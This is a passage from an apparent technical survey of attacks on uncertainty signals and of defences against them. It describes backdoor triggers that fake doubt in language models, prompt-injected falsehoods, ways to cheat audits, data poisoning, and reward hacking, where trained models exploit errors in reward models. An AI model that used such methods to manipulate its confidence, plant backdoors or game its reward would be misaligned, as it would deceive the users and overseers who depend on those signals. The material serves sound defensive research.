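where $P$ gives the model's probabilities for the options, $y$ is its original answer and $U$ gives every option the same probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $P$ is from $U$. This term applies only to questions with the trigger and flattens the probabilities. The second term keeps the original answer on top.

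The two aims are compatible because the top answer needs only a small lead. With six options and $\lambda=10$, for example, the formula is lowest when the original answer has a probability of 0.242 and each of the others has 0.152. The model still chooses the same answer, but the entropy is 1.77, close to the maximum of 1.79, so any reasonable threshold would flag the question.

The test used a fifth dataset, on document summaries. With the simplest trigger, the attack succeeded on 100% of questions for Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and on 97.2% for Yi-34B. Zeng and colleagues count a success when the trigger raises uncertainty by any amount. They measure uncertainty by both entropy and the size of a conformal prediction set, and report the lower of the two success rates.

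They also say the backdoor leaves the chosen answer unchanged. They checked this by comparing accuracy with and without the trigger, which can miss changes from right to wrong that are offset by changes from wrong to right. Still, the training method gives good reason to expect few changes.

The effect carried over to subjects and prompts outside the fine-tuning data, though less reliably for Mistral-7B. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the success rate stayed at 100% for the other three models but fell to 76.8% for Mistral-7B. On biomedical exam questions, which had four options instead of six, the success rate was high for the other three but 57.2% for Mistral-7B. A trigger that moved entropy up or down at random would succeed about half the time by the entropy measure, so the 57.2% rate may reflect only a weak effect.

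Zeng and colleagues tried three defences on Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning on another 2,000 clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100%. Filtering out words that raise the prompt's perplexity lowered it to 98%, and removing the 20% of weights closest to zero lowered it to 76.8%.

These experiments create only false doubt. A backdoor can also do the opposite and make a model report high belief in false answers.

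### The same answer with reversed confidence

Galil and El-Yaniv reversed the confidence ranking of image classifiers without changing the predicted class. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues did the same for models that answer questions about an image in free text, in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026). The attacker has the model's weights and can change each colour value in the image by up to 8 levels out of 255, but every character of the answer must stay the same.

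The attack targets seven confidence scores. One is the probability of the answer's tokens. Others come from probes, small classifiers trained to predict from a network's internal numbers whether its answer is right. The attack uses projected gradient descent to alter each image so that the score is as low or as high as possible. It then generates the answer again and rejects any altered image that changes the answer.

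The experiment covered four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and three question datasets. Each pairing of a model and a dataset used 1,000 answers, half of them right. Before the attack, the median AUROC across the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83. When the attacker knew which answers were right, the median fell to 0.09 or lower in every pairing, so the scores almost always ranked wrong answers above right ones. AUROC ended below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 combinations of score, model and dataset.

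An attacker without the labels can treat high confidence as a sign that an answer is right, and so lower high scores and raise low ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this for two of the seven scores. The AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, which is less extreme than with the labels but still worse than chance.

They explain the damage by splitting the pairs of right and wrong answers into two groups. Let $w$ be the share of pairs in which both answers have the same text. Then

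$$A=w\,A_{\text{same}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{different}},$$

where $A$ is the overall AUROC and the other two terms are the AUROC within each group. Suppose a model answers "yes" to two questions and is right about only one. The text can't distinguish them, so the detector depends entirely on the score. If the attacker can move both scores anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9, they can give the right answer 0.2 and the wrong one 0.9.

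Only one score stayed above 0.5, in a case with many identical answers where the attacker often could not move the scores far enough to overlap. There $w$ was 0.525, and the two groups had AUROCs of 0.567 and 0.467, which gives 0.520 overall, close enough to 0.5 that the difference could be due to chance.

An attacker who keeps the text fixed can still change the probabilities of tokens the model did not choose. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with a limit on the KL divergence between the original and attacked probabilities at each position in the answer. For one of the probes, an average of 62% of the reversal remained with a limit of 0.2, and 36% with a limit of 0.05. At the lower limit, results for three of the four models moved back towards chance. The text of an answer does not determine the confidence, but part of the reversal depends on probabilities that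 the text does not show.

The practical damage depends on the threshold for accepting answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set one at which the system accepted 10% of wrong answers before the attack. An attack aimed at a different score then made the system accept up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In one of the balanced tests, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. After the researchers adjusted for each model's normal error rate, an attack aimed directly at the flag made it worse in all 12 combinations than accepting every answer.

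Training the probes on attacked images did not solve the problem. In one case, stronger training raised the AUROC from 0.061 to 0.385 under attack but lowered it from 0.865 to 0.629 without an attack. The main networks stayed fixed, so retraining them might work better.

A developer can instead give the image, the question and the answer to a separate model and ask whether the answer is right. The next table shows how well this held up, averaged over 12 pairs of models.

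| Attacker's access to the separate model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None; images made to fool the answering model | 0.571 |
| Sees only its yes-or-no decisions | 0.601 |
| Sees its scores | 0.480 |
| Has its weights | 0.287 |

On the same images made to fool the answering model, that model's own internal score had an AUROC of about 0.05. A separate check works much better when the attacker has no access to it, but its AUROC of 0.571 is not far above chance, and an attacker who can see the scores removes even that advantage.

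The attack requires the answering model's weights and a new calculation for every image, and the altered images do not work on other models. Strong JPEG compression reduced the range over which the attacker could move a score by between a quarter and two thirds. With answers of around 90 tokens, the probes of two models kept an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.62 under attack. The main tests did not include agreement between repeated answers or verbalised confidence.

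### When uncertainty reveals an attack

All these attacks target the confidence score. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer may accidentally raise the model's uncertainty, and a flag for high uncertainty could then reveal the attack.

*Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) studies an intermediary, such as a malicious browser extension, that alters a user's question on its way to the model. It tests seven models on factual questions they had answered correctly without interference. Adding an instruction to answer wrongly produced wrong answers in 55.3% of cases, adding a false fact relevant to the question did so in 42.9%, and adding an unrelated fact did so in 26.3%.

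The table shows the average entropy per token for four of the models on one dataset, TriviaQA. The percentage in brackets is the share of answers that the attack made wrong.

| Model | No attack | Instruction | False fact | Unrelated fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.28 | 0.75 (24.9%) | 0.33 (38.8%) | 0.48 (18.0%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.23 | 0.73 (32.5%) | 0.25 (46.1%) | 0.27 (15.4%) |
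| Llama-2-13B | 0.19 | 0.51 (72.5%) | 0.22 (63.6%) | 0.25 (29.5%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.21 | 0.60 (43.2%) | 0.19 (69.2%) | 0.28 (23.6%) |

Instructing the models to answer wrongly raised their uncertainty sharply, while giving them a false fact hardly raised it. The false fact was the most effective attack on Phi-3.5-mini, yet it made the model slightly more certain than it was without interference. A likely reason is that the instruction spreads probability among the many possible wrong answers, while a false fact supplies one for the model to repeat.

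Fastowski and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise attacks from entropy, perplexity and average token probability. The average AUROC was 0.948 for the instruction, 0.867 for the false fact and 0.890 for the unrelated fact, so the three measures together seem to carry more information than the averages in the table suggest. But each classifier had to detect only one known type of attack, and a single classifier for all three did worse.

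The attacker in these tests did not know that anyone was checking the model's uncertainty. Fastowski and colleagues did not test attackers who try to keep that uncertainty from rising, which they leave to future work. For several of the models, such an attacker could start by using a false fact instead of an instruction.

Combining several signals might make detection more reliable. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines three versions of Llama-3-8B. The first gives no answer if the entropy of its first token is above a threshold. The second is trained to state whether it is sure of its answer. The third removes the strongest direction of variation from its internal representations, on the theory that attacks exploit it. A small network uses 31 features of the input and the three models, including entropy, stated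 certainty and the size of the third model's correction, to choose which model to use.

On FEVER, a set of factual claims to check, the reported success rate of standard word and character attacks fell from 75.50% to 13.23%. The defence refused 81.11% of the attacked inputs and answered 89.38% of the rest correctly. These last two figures imply wrong answers to only about 2% of all attacked inputs, well below the reported 13.23%, so the paper may define success differently for this defence.

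In the same results, the refusals also left the combined system with fewer correct answers than the undefended model, about 17% of attacked inputs compared with 24%. The geometric version alone never refused and answered 76.25% correctly. The combined defence is useful where a wrong answer does much more harm than a refusal. An attacker who wants to create false doubt would already succeed four times out of five, using attacks not designed for that purpose. The system also refused 14.11% of ordinary inputs on this dataset.

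Entropy was again a weaker sign of some harmful attacks than of others. Replacing words with similar ones raised entropy by 0.55 on average and fooled the undefended model 65% of the time. Character edits raised it by only 0.12 but fooled the model 88% of the time. Mixed character and word changes raised it by 0.30 and fooled the model 98% of the time.

Abouzaid and colleagues used existing attacks that did not target the defence, and left attacks on the whole system to future work. Neither paper therefore shows that measuring uncertainty still detects attacks designed to keep it low. Carlini and Wagner's work on image detectors gives reason to expect much lower detection rates in that case. These checks may still catch attackers who do not know that uncertainty is being measured.

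### When repeated answers stop varying

Agreement between repeated answers can become a weaker sign of correctness even without an attacker. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and makes similar ones more likely. This may narrow the variety of a model's output, in which case repeated samples will agree more often even when the answer is wrong.

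Altering the prompt between samples might recover some of the lost signal, because an unsure model may change its answer when the wording changes, even if it gives the same answer to identical prompts. Attackers can use the same sensitivity, as Obadinma and Zhu do when they reword a question to lower confidence. Altering the prompt would also give little protection against a false fact that stays in every version, since the samples could still agree on the answer it supports.

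## A company that fakes doubt to deny a service

A model's owner chooses its weights, so it doesn't need to alter images or prompts as an outsider would. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Refusing them openly could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender marks them as "uncertain" and sends them through a long review or keeps asking for more documents until they give up. The regulator sees few refusals, and the lender can say it delayed the applications out of caution.

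The lender's system abstains when the largest softmax probability is below a threshold, so the lender trains the network to keep that probability low for unwanted applicants. The lender also wants the predictions for these applicants to stay correct, so that it can still use the predictions and an audit of accuracy will find nothing wrong.

### Lowering confidence in a chosen region

Rabanser and colleagues prove that an owner can do this to any feed-forward network. The owner picks a box of inputs by setting a lower and an upper limit on some of the features, such as an age between 18 and 35. By adding units to the network, the owner can then change its logits from $f(x)$ to

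$$f'(x)=\begin{cases}f(x)+c & \text{if } x \text{ is inside the box,}\\ f(x) & \text{if it is outside,}\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is any list of non-negative numbers. To lower confidence, the owner adds to the logits of the wrong classes. Suppose "will repay" has a logit of 4 and "will default" a logit of 0, which gives a confidence of 0.98. Adding 3.5 to the second logit lowers the confidence to 0.62, and the prediction is still "will repay".

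The added units detect whether an input is in the box. For one feature $x$ with limits $a$ and $b$, a simplified version starts with

$$u=\frac{1}{m}\bigl[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-m)\bigr],$$

which is 0 up to $a$ and 1 from $a+m$ onwards. A mirror-image pair of units gives a value $v$ that is 1 up to $b-m$ and 0 from $b$ onwards. Another unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v-1)$, which is positive only between $a$ and $b$. Later layers pass this signal on unchanged, and the last one multiplies it by $c$ and adds it to the logits. The owner needs one such group of units for each feature with limits. The output of a ReLU network can't jump, so the shift builds up over a margin $m$ just inside each limit, but the owner can make $m$ as small as they like.

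The lemma limits what a proof of correct computation can achieve in an audit. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) proposes using such proofs to show that a financial institution's credit risk scores come from its approved model. This would stop a lender from running the model and then reporting a different number. It would not expose the altered network, because a low score is that network's correct output for the unwanted applicants. A proof that the lender trained the network in the ordinary way would rule out weights set by hand, but Rabanser and colleagues say such proofs are feasible only for simple models.

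### The Mirage training loss

Adding units by hand becomes cumbersome when the owner wants fine control over the confidence scores. Rabanser and colleagues therefore developed Mirage, which produces a similar effect by training. The owner starts with an ordinary network, calibrates it by temperature scaling and then fine-tunes it with the loss

$$L(x,y)=\begin{cases}-\log f(y|x) & \text{if } x \text{ is outside the target group,}\\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(\cdot|x)\,\|\,t(\cdot|y)\bigr) & \text{if it is inside.}\end{cases}$$

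Here $f$ gives the network's probabilities and $y$ is the correct class. Outside the group, this is the usual training loss. Inside it, the KL divergence pulls the probabilities towards a nearly flat target $t$. With $K$ classes, the target is

$$t(k|y)=\begin{cases}e+\dfrac{1-e}{K} & \text{if } k=y,\\[2mm] \dfrac{1-e}{K} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $e$ is the extra probability for the correct class. With 20 classes and $e=0.15$, the correct class gets $0.15+0.85/20=0.1925$ and each of the others gets 0.0425. The correct class is still more than four times as likely as any other, so the answer stays right, but almost any threshold would flag the case.

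The backdoor that Zeng, Jin and colleagues planted in language models similarly flattens the probabilities, but only when the prompt contains a trigger. Mirage needs no trigger because it acts on the applicant's own characteristics.

One test used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 larger groups. The network had to recognise the larger groups, and the attack targeted willows, which belong to the group "trees" and make up 1% of the images. With $e=0.15$, the attack lowered overall accuracy from 83.98% to 83.92%. The next table shows how $e$ affects the result. The overlap compares the confidence scores of willows with those of all other images, and a low value means a threshold can separate the two sets well.

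| $e$ | Target confidence | Accuracy on willows | ECE | Calibration error in the targeted bin | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 91.98% | 0.066 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 0 | 0.05 | 6.11% | 0.070 | 0.069 | 0.02 |
| 0.15 | 0.1925 | 92.15% | 0.182 | 0.585 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 92.21% | 0.128 | 0.157 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 92.29% | 0.068 | 0.122 | 0.26 |

If the owner keeps the answers right, a low $e$ separates the target group cleanly but leaves a large gap between confidence and accuracy that an auditor can find. Raising $e$ makes the manipulation harder to detect, but more of the unwanted cases will pass the threshold.

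The willows alone can't have caused the rise in ECE at $e=0.15$. They are 1% of the images, so changing their confidence can change the ECE by at most 0.02, and the reported rise is 0.116. The confidence of other images must have changed too, which Rabanser and colleagues don't explain. If only the willows' confidence had changed, their gap of about 0.73 would have added roughly 0.007 to the ECE, and an auditor who looked only at that average could easily have missed it.

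The test closest to the lender's case used a dataset of loans. The target group was applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, and it made up 2.16% of the data. With two classes and $e=0.2$, the target confidence is 0.6. Overall accuracy was 91.71% before the attack and 91.78% after it, while accuracy within the group went from 93.61% to 93.73%. The ECE rose from 0.009 to 0.029, and the calibration error in the targeted bin was 0.11. A bin containing only the target group would have an error of about 0.34, so other applicants with confidence near 0.6 probably lowered the bin's error.

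### Auditing calibration without seeing the model

A lender may refuse to show an auditor its model, which is valuable and confidential. Confidential Guardian, the audit that Rabanser and colleagues propose, checks the model's calibration while keeping its weights hidden. The auditor supplies a reference dataset with known answers and sets a threshold $\alpha$ for the largest acceptable calibration error. The audit then has four steps:

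1. The company commits to its model. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the auditor can't see the contents, and the company can't change them later.
2. The company runs the model on every reference case and gives a zero-knowledge proof that each prediction came from the committed model. The auditor doesn't see the predictions.
3. The company proves which confidence bin each prediction belongs to. For every bin, the protocol keeps three hidden totals: the number of cases, the sum of their confidence scores and the number of right answers.
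4. The company proves that the gap between accuracy and average confidence is below $\alpha$ in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The company can't falsify the hidden numbers because each one comes with a tag. For a hidden number $x$, the company holds $x$ and the tag $M_x$, while the auditor holds two secret keys, $K_x$ and $\Delta$. They satisfy

$$M_x=K_x+\Delta x.$$

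As a small example, suppose all arithmetic is modulo 101, so that only the remainder after division by 101 counts. With $x=7$, $K_x=20$ and $\Delta=15$, the tag is 125, which leaves 24. To pretend that $x$ is 8, the company would need the tag 39, which it could find only by guessing $\Delta$. Real protocols use numbers so large that a guess would almost certainly fail. The sum of two tags, $M_x+M_y$, is also a valid tag for $x+y$ with the key $K_x+K_y$. Both sides can therefore add hidden numbers with little computation, which suits calibration error because it consists mostly of sums.

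Checking every bin is stricter than checking the ECE. In the willow test, the targeted bin's error of 0.58 would exceed any sensible threshold $\alpha$, but choosing $\alpha$ is harder when the gap is smaller. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03, since no real model is perfectly calibrated. The same limit may be too strict for a single bin. If a bin holds 100 cases with a confidence of 0.5, chance alone typically moves its accuracy by about 0.05, so an honest company would often fail.

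The time and communication an audit needs depend on the size of the network. For the loan model, the audit took 0.42 seconds and 2.79 MB of communication per reference case, or about an hour for the 9,000 cases in the dataset. For a large image model that estimates age from photographs of faces, Rabanser and colleagues report 333 seconds and 1.27 GB per case, so auditing with all 4,741 reference images would take 18 days and 6 terabytes of communication. These figures come from simulating both parties on one laptop, and the image figures are partly estimates. Splitting the work among many machines would reduce the time.

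Passing the audit protects customers only if the company keeps using the audited model. To show that it does, the company would have to prove that each customer's score came from the committed model. Waiting an extra half a second for the proof is no obstacle for a loan decision, but waiting several minutes per photograph would rule out many uses of an image model.

### How a dishonest company could still pass

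The audit can find false doubt only among the kinds of people its reference data include. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of the target group from the reference data, the attack became much harder to detect. With the whole group missing, the models still looked slightly underconfident, probably because the attack also lowered their confidence in similar cases outside the group. An auditor who doesn't know which group a lender wants to avoid needs data on every group the lender might target.

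A failed audit does not prove dishonesty either, because models can be badly calibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate further. A high abstention rate for one group is even weaker evidence. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that models that abstain when their confidence is low already do so more often for small groups, because they have fewer examples of them. A dishonest lender could offer this as an innocent explanation, but a calibration check can refute it if the model reports 60% confidence for the group and is right 94% of the time.

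However, a model that is genuinely uncertain passes the audit, even if the company caused the uncertainty. With $e=0$, the attack on willows no longer favoured the correct class. Accuracy on willows fell to 6.11%, close to the model's low confidence, so its calibration looked almost normal. Rabanser and colleagues say an audit of accuracy would easily catch this, but the auditor would have to check the right group, because overall accuracy fell only from 83.98% to 82.43%. The company would lose its good predictions for these cases, though a lender that only wants to turn people away may not need them. A company could also leave the model uncertain about a group without any attack, by not collecting data on that group.

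A company could also hide the targeted group among applicants for whom the model is overconfident. Suppose a bin at a confidence of 0.6 holds 100 targeted applicants, 94 of whom the model gets right. If the company adds 400 other applicants at the same confidence, and the model gets 206 of them right, the bin's accuracy is 300 out of 500, or 0.6, so the audit would find no gap. Rabanser and colleagues tested Mirage without this kind of disguise. Checking calibration separately for each group would expose it, but the auditor would again have to choose the right groups.

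A company that knows the reference data in advance may have an easier route. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack on other zero-knowledge audits. In its example, an insurer wants to refuse claims but must pass an accuracy audit. The insurer puts the audit cases in its training data with the right answers, then surrounds each one with slightly altered copies labelled "refuse". A decision tree trained on these data is right about every audit case and refuses almost everything else. In the experiments, a model could have over 99% accuracy in the audit and less than 30% on fresh data from the same source. A proof of correct training would not expose the attack, because the insurer does train the model correctly. The false data also passed a standard statistical test that compared them with the audit data.

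Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. Confidential Guardian was not among the nine, and they attacked audits of accuracy, fairness and privacy, not calibration. But its protocol treats the reference data as public from the start, and the lemma suggests how a company could exploit this. After lowering confidence for the whole group, the company could draw a tiny box around each reference case and raise the logit of the correct class inside it. Confidence would then look normal in the audit, while real applicants would almost never fall inside a box.

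The remedy of Luck and colleagues is to change the order of events. The company commits to its model first, and only then does the auditor draw fresh cases. For an audit of accuracy with $n$ cases and a margin of $\delta$, they show that the chance of passing a model whose true error exceeds the limit by more than $2\delta$ is at most

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2},$$

where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 0.02, this is below 0.001. The auditor has to collect new data for each audit, since the company usually sees the old cases during the proof.

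Audits without cryptographic proofs are even easier to cheat, because the company can give the auditor different answers from those it gives customers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements and deleted the advertisements those searches returned. Godinot and colleagues also calculate that, in an audit of 400 cases, a company needs to alter only two answers to hide a difference of 0.01 in approval rates between two groups of equal size.

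In their protocol, the company answers a much larger set of cases, and the auditor uses a cryptographic technique to retrieve only some of the answers without revealing which. To be likely to pass, the company must then falsify many more answers, which makes it more likely to change one where the auditor already knows its usual answer. The protocol adds little computation, so it could be useful for models too large for zero-knowledge proofs. Godinot and colleagues present it for fairness audits of yes-or-no decisions, though they say the idea does not depend on the measure. The protocol alone would not detect Mirage, because a company using Mirage can give the auditor and its customers the same answers.

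### Outsiders who overload the reviewers

The lender wants a chosen few to end up in a slow review. An outsider may instead want to send so many cases to review that the reviewers can't keep up. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied systems that accept a prediction only if they can prove that no small change to the input would alter it. When the proof fails, the system abstains and uses a fallback, such as a person. The average cost per case is

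$$c_{\text{total}}=c_{\text{model}}+a\,c_{\text{fallback}},$$

where $a$ is the share of cases in which the system abstains. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about 1,000 times as long as a model. If the model costs 1 unit and the person 1,000, raising $a$ from 3% to 66% raises the average cost from 31 to 661.

In one of their examples, an app store scans new apps for malware and sends any app whose result isn't robust to human reviewers. An attacker poisons the public data used to train the scanner, then puts a harmless-looking trigger into a popular code library. Every app that uses the library needs a manual review, and the backlog delays every developer's updates and new apps.

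They tested such an attack on handwritten digits by adding training images with a small white square in the corner and random labels. Because the labels followed no pattern, the network could not learn a stable answer for images with the square. Adding poisoned images equal to 1% of the clean training set cut the share of images with the square that received a proved prediction from 88.3% to 3.5%. For images without the square, the share fell by only about one percentage point, so ordinary tests would hardly reveal the attack.

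An attacker who supplies the trained model has more control. In that version of the attack, the share of triggered images with a proof fell by up to 95 percentage points, while the network still classified 98.6% of them correctly. As with Mirage, the system abstained even when its answers were right. A calibration audit would probably miss such a backdoor because the reference data would not contain the trigger.

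Three existing defences against backdoors also failed. Two look for signs of a trigger that pushes images towards a particular class, but this trigger has no target class. The third removes units that are rarely active on clean data. Removing three quarters of the units in one layer raised the share of triggered images with a proof to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% for clean images. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must handle the system's full load, because an attacker can activate it at will. For the app store, that would mean employing enough reviewers to check every app by hand.

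## Training that exploits an uncertainty penalty, and agents that defer when unsure

Training can unintentionally make an uncertainty flag wrong. When a developer rewards a model for outputs that score well and look certain, training also reinforces outputs that do so by exploiting an error in the score.

### Reward models and over-optimisation

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_2$ to answer $y_1$ for the prompt $x$ is

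$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\right)}},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. The language model, called the policy and written $\pi$, then learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\bigr).$$

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$. Best-of-$n$ sampling is simpler and leaves the policy unchanged. It samples $n$ answers from the policy and returns the one with the highest score.

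A reward model that is accurate on average can still misdirect this process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, explains that optimisation can concentrate on answers that the model greatly overrates. Suppose 1,000 answers all have a true quality of 5, and the reward model's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring answer will typically score about 8.2, but its true quality is still 5. If training continues, the score often keeps rising while the true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

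### Penalising disagreement

One remedy is to train several reward models and lower an answer's score when they disagree. If $\bar r$ is the mean of their scores and $s$ the standard deviation, the answer gets

$$R=\bar r-k\,s,$$

where $k$ sets the size of the penalty. The table compares this rule, with $k=1$, to two others for an ensemble of four.

| Answer | Four scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus standard deviation |
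|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Exploit that fools two models | 12, 10, 4, 2 | 7 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Exploit that fools all four alike | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The mean alone can't separate the first exploit from the honest answer, but the penalty cuts the exploit's score to 2.9. The second exploit gets no penalty because the models agree on it, so it beats the honest answer under every rule. Training therefore rewards moving from the first kind of exploit to the second. Raising $k$ makes this worse because the models usually disagree somewhat on honest answers too.

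The penalty also requires the models to score answers on the same scale. Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between scores, so one model's scores for a prompt could all be 10 higher and fit the data equally well. The ensemble would then appear to disagree about every answer. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a small term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

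### Two tests from 2023

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of each answer. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) followed an earlier design by Gao and colleagues in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges. Their gold model, with 7 billion parameters, labelled the training pairs for reward models with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, then scored the policy's answers to measure their true quality. In some tests they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

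Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single model, and by about 75% with the noisy labels. The plain mean still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. Taking the lowest score did not, and neither did subtracting half the variance from the mean. (The variance is a harsher penalty than the standard deviation when disagreement is large, and would give the first exploit in the table a score of −1.5.)

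In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it on their own. Adding a small penalty (weight 0.01) for moving away from the starting policy eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times for each task. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size, so they could compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning.

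On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But their ratings differed on the answers that optimisation selected. Two models from different pretraining runs selected different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same run agreed more often, and they also scored one another's top choices too highly.

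Ensembles of models from different runs worked better for this reason. In best-of-$n$ sampling on the Reddit task, the summaries they chose beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles from a single run and 85.3% for single models. The rule for combining the scores made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging out individual errors, and the penalty for disagreement added little.

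Those win rates come from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share the ensemble's errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM-2, which was not trained on those data, as the judge, they found more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

They also identified five exploits that the ensembles did not prevent:

- A chat assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that form.
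- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied much more of the original text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- The short summaries also left out numbers, which removes one way to be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers, but may all extrapolate the same way far from the training data. Training can move the policy into a region where every reward model is wrong and they disagree little. An attacker who perturbs images can also push every member of an ensemble in one direction, but here ordinary training caused the shared error. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that dropout has the same weakness, since it doesn't measure distance from the training data either.

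Both studies used models that are small by current standards. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the gap between models from different pretraining runs did not disappear as the models got larger, but the largest reward models in that comparison had only 3 billion parameters.

### Reward penalties since 2025

Later work has given these rules a common basis. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score with a probability distribution over scores and derive the cautious reward

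$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr].$$

A very large $\beta$ gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. In between, the first two terms of a series expansion are the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is the penalty that Coste and colleagues used. With $\beta=2$, the full formula gives 4.1 for the scores 12, 10, 4 and 2. If all four scores are 9, however, it gives 9 for every $\beta$, so no rule in this family can catch an error that the whole ensemble shares.

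The remaining option within this approach is to make the ensemble members' errors differ, which is hard to ensure. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that using different seeds, or even different models, does not guarantee different errors on the answers that optimisation reaches. It also describes a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. They attributed this partly to fine-tuning all the members from one language model.

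More diverse ensembles also take more computation. Developers can save computation by giving one shared network several output layers, or by fine-tuning a small set of extra weights for each member. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which fine-tuning extra weights resisted reward hacking better. This fits the findings of Eisenstein and colleagues, because members that share everything except an output layer can't differ much in their errors.

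*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) adds human disagreement as a second signal, reducing the reward when either the models in the ensemble or the human annotators disagree among themselves. This could catch an answer that the annotators disagree about even though the models agree. It would probably miss a style that both score too highly, such as confident-looking lists.

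*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalises an answer for how far its features lie from those of answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning. The distance takes the covariance of those earlier answers' features into account, as the Mahalanobis distance does. Such a penalty can catch an exploit that every reward model scores too highly. If the answer scored 9, 9, 9 and 9 lies at a distance of 4, and the honest answer scores 7 and lies at a distance of 1, subtracting the distance leaves 5 and 6, so the honest answer ranks higher. But a policy trained on reward minus distance can learn exploits that keep the distance small, much as Borji's attack did against a Mahalanobis detector.

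### An agent that plans for the worst plausible case

An uncertainty penalty only changes which output scores best, and the system still produces that output. Several proposals for advanced agents would instead have the agent hand over the decision when its leading hypotheses disagree. These hypotheses act like ensemble members, but the theory assumes that one of them is true.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent with many world-models that predict observations and rewards from past events and the agent's actions. The agent gives each model a starting weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predict well gain weight. It then selects models in order of weight, highest first, until they hold a share $\beta$ of the total, and chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.

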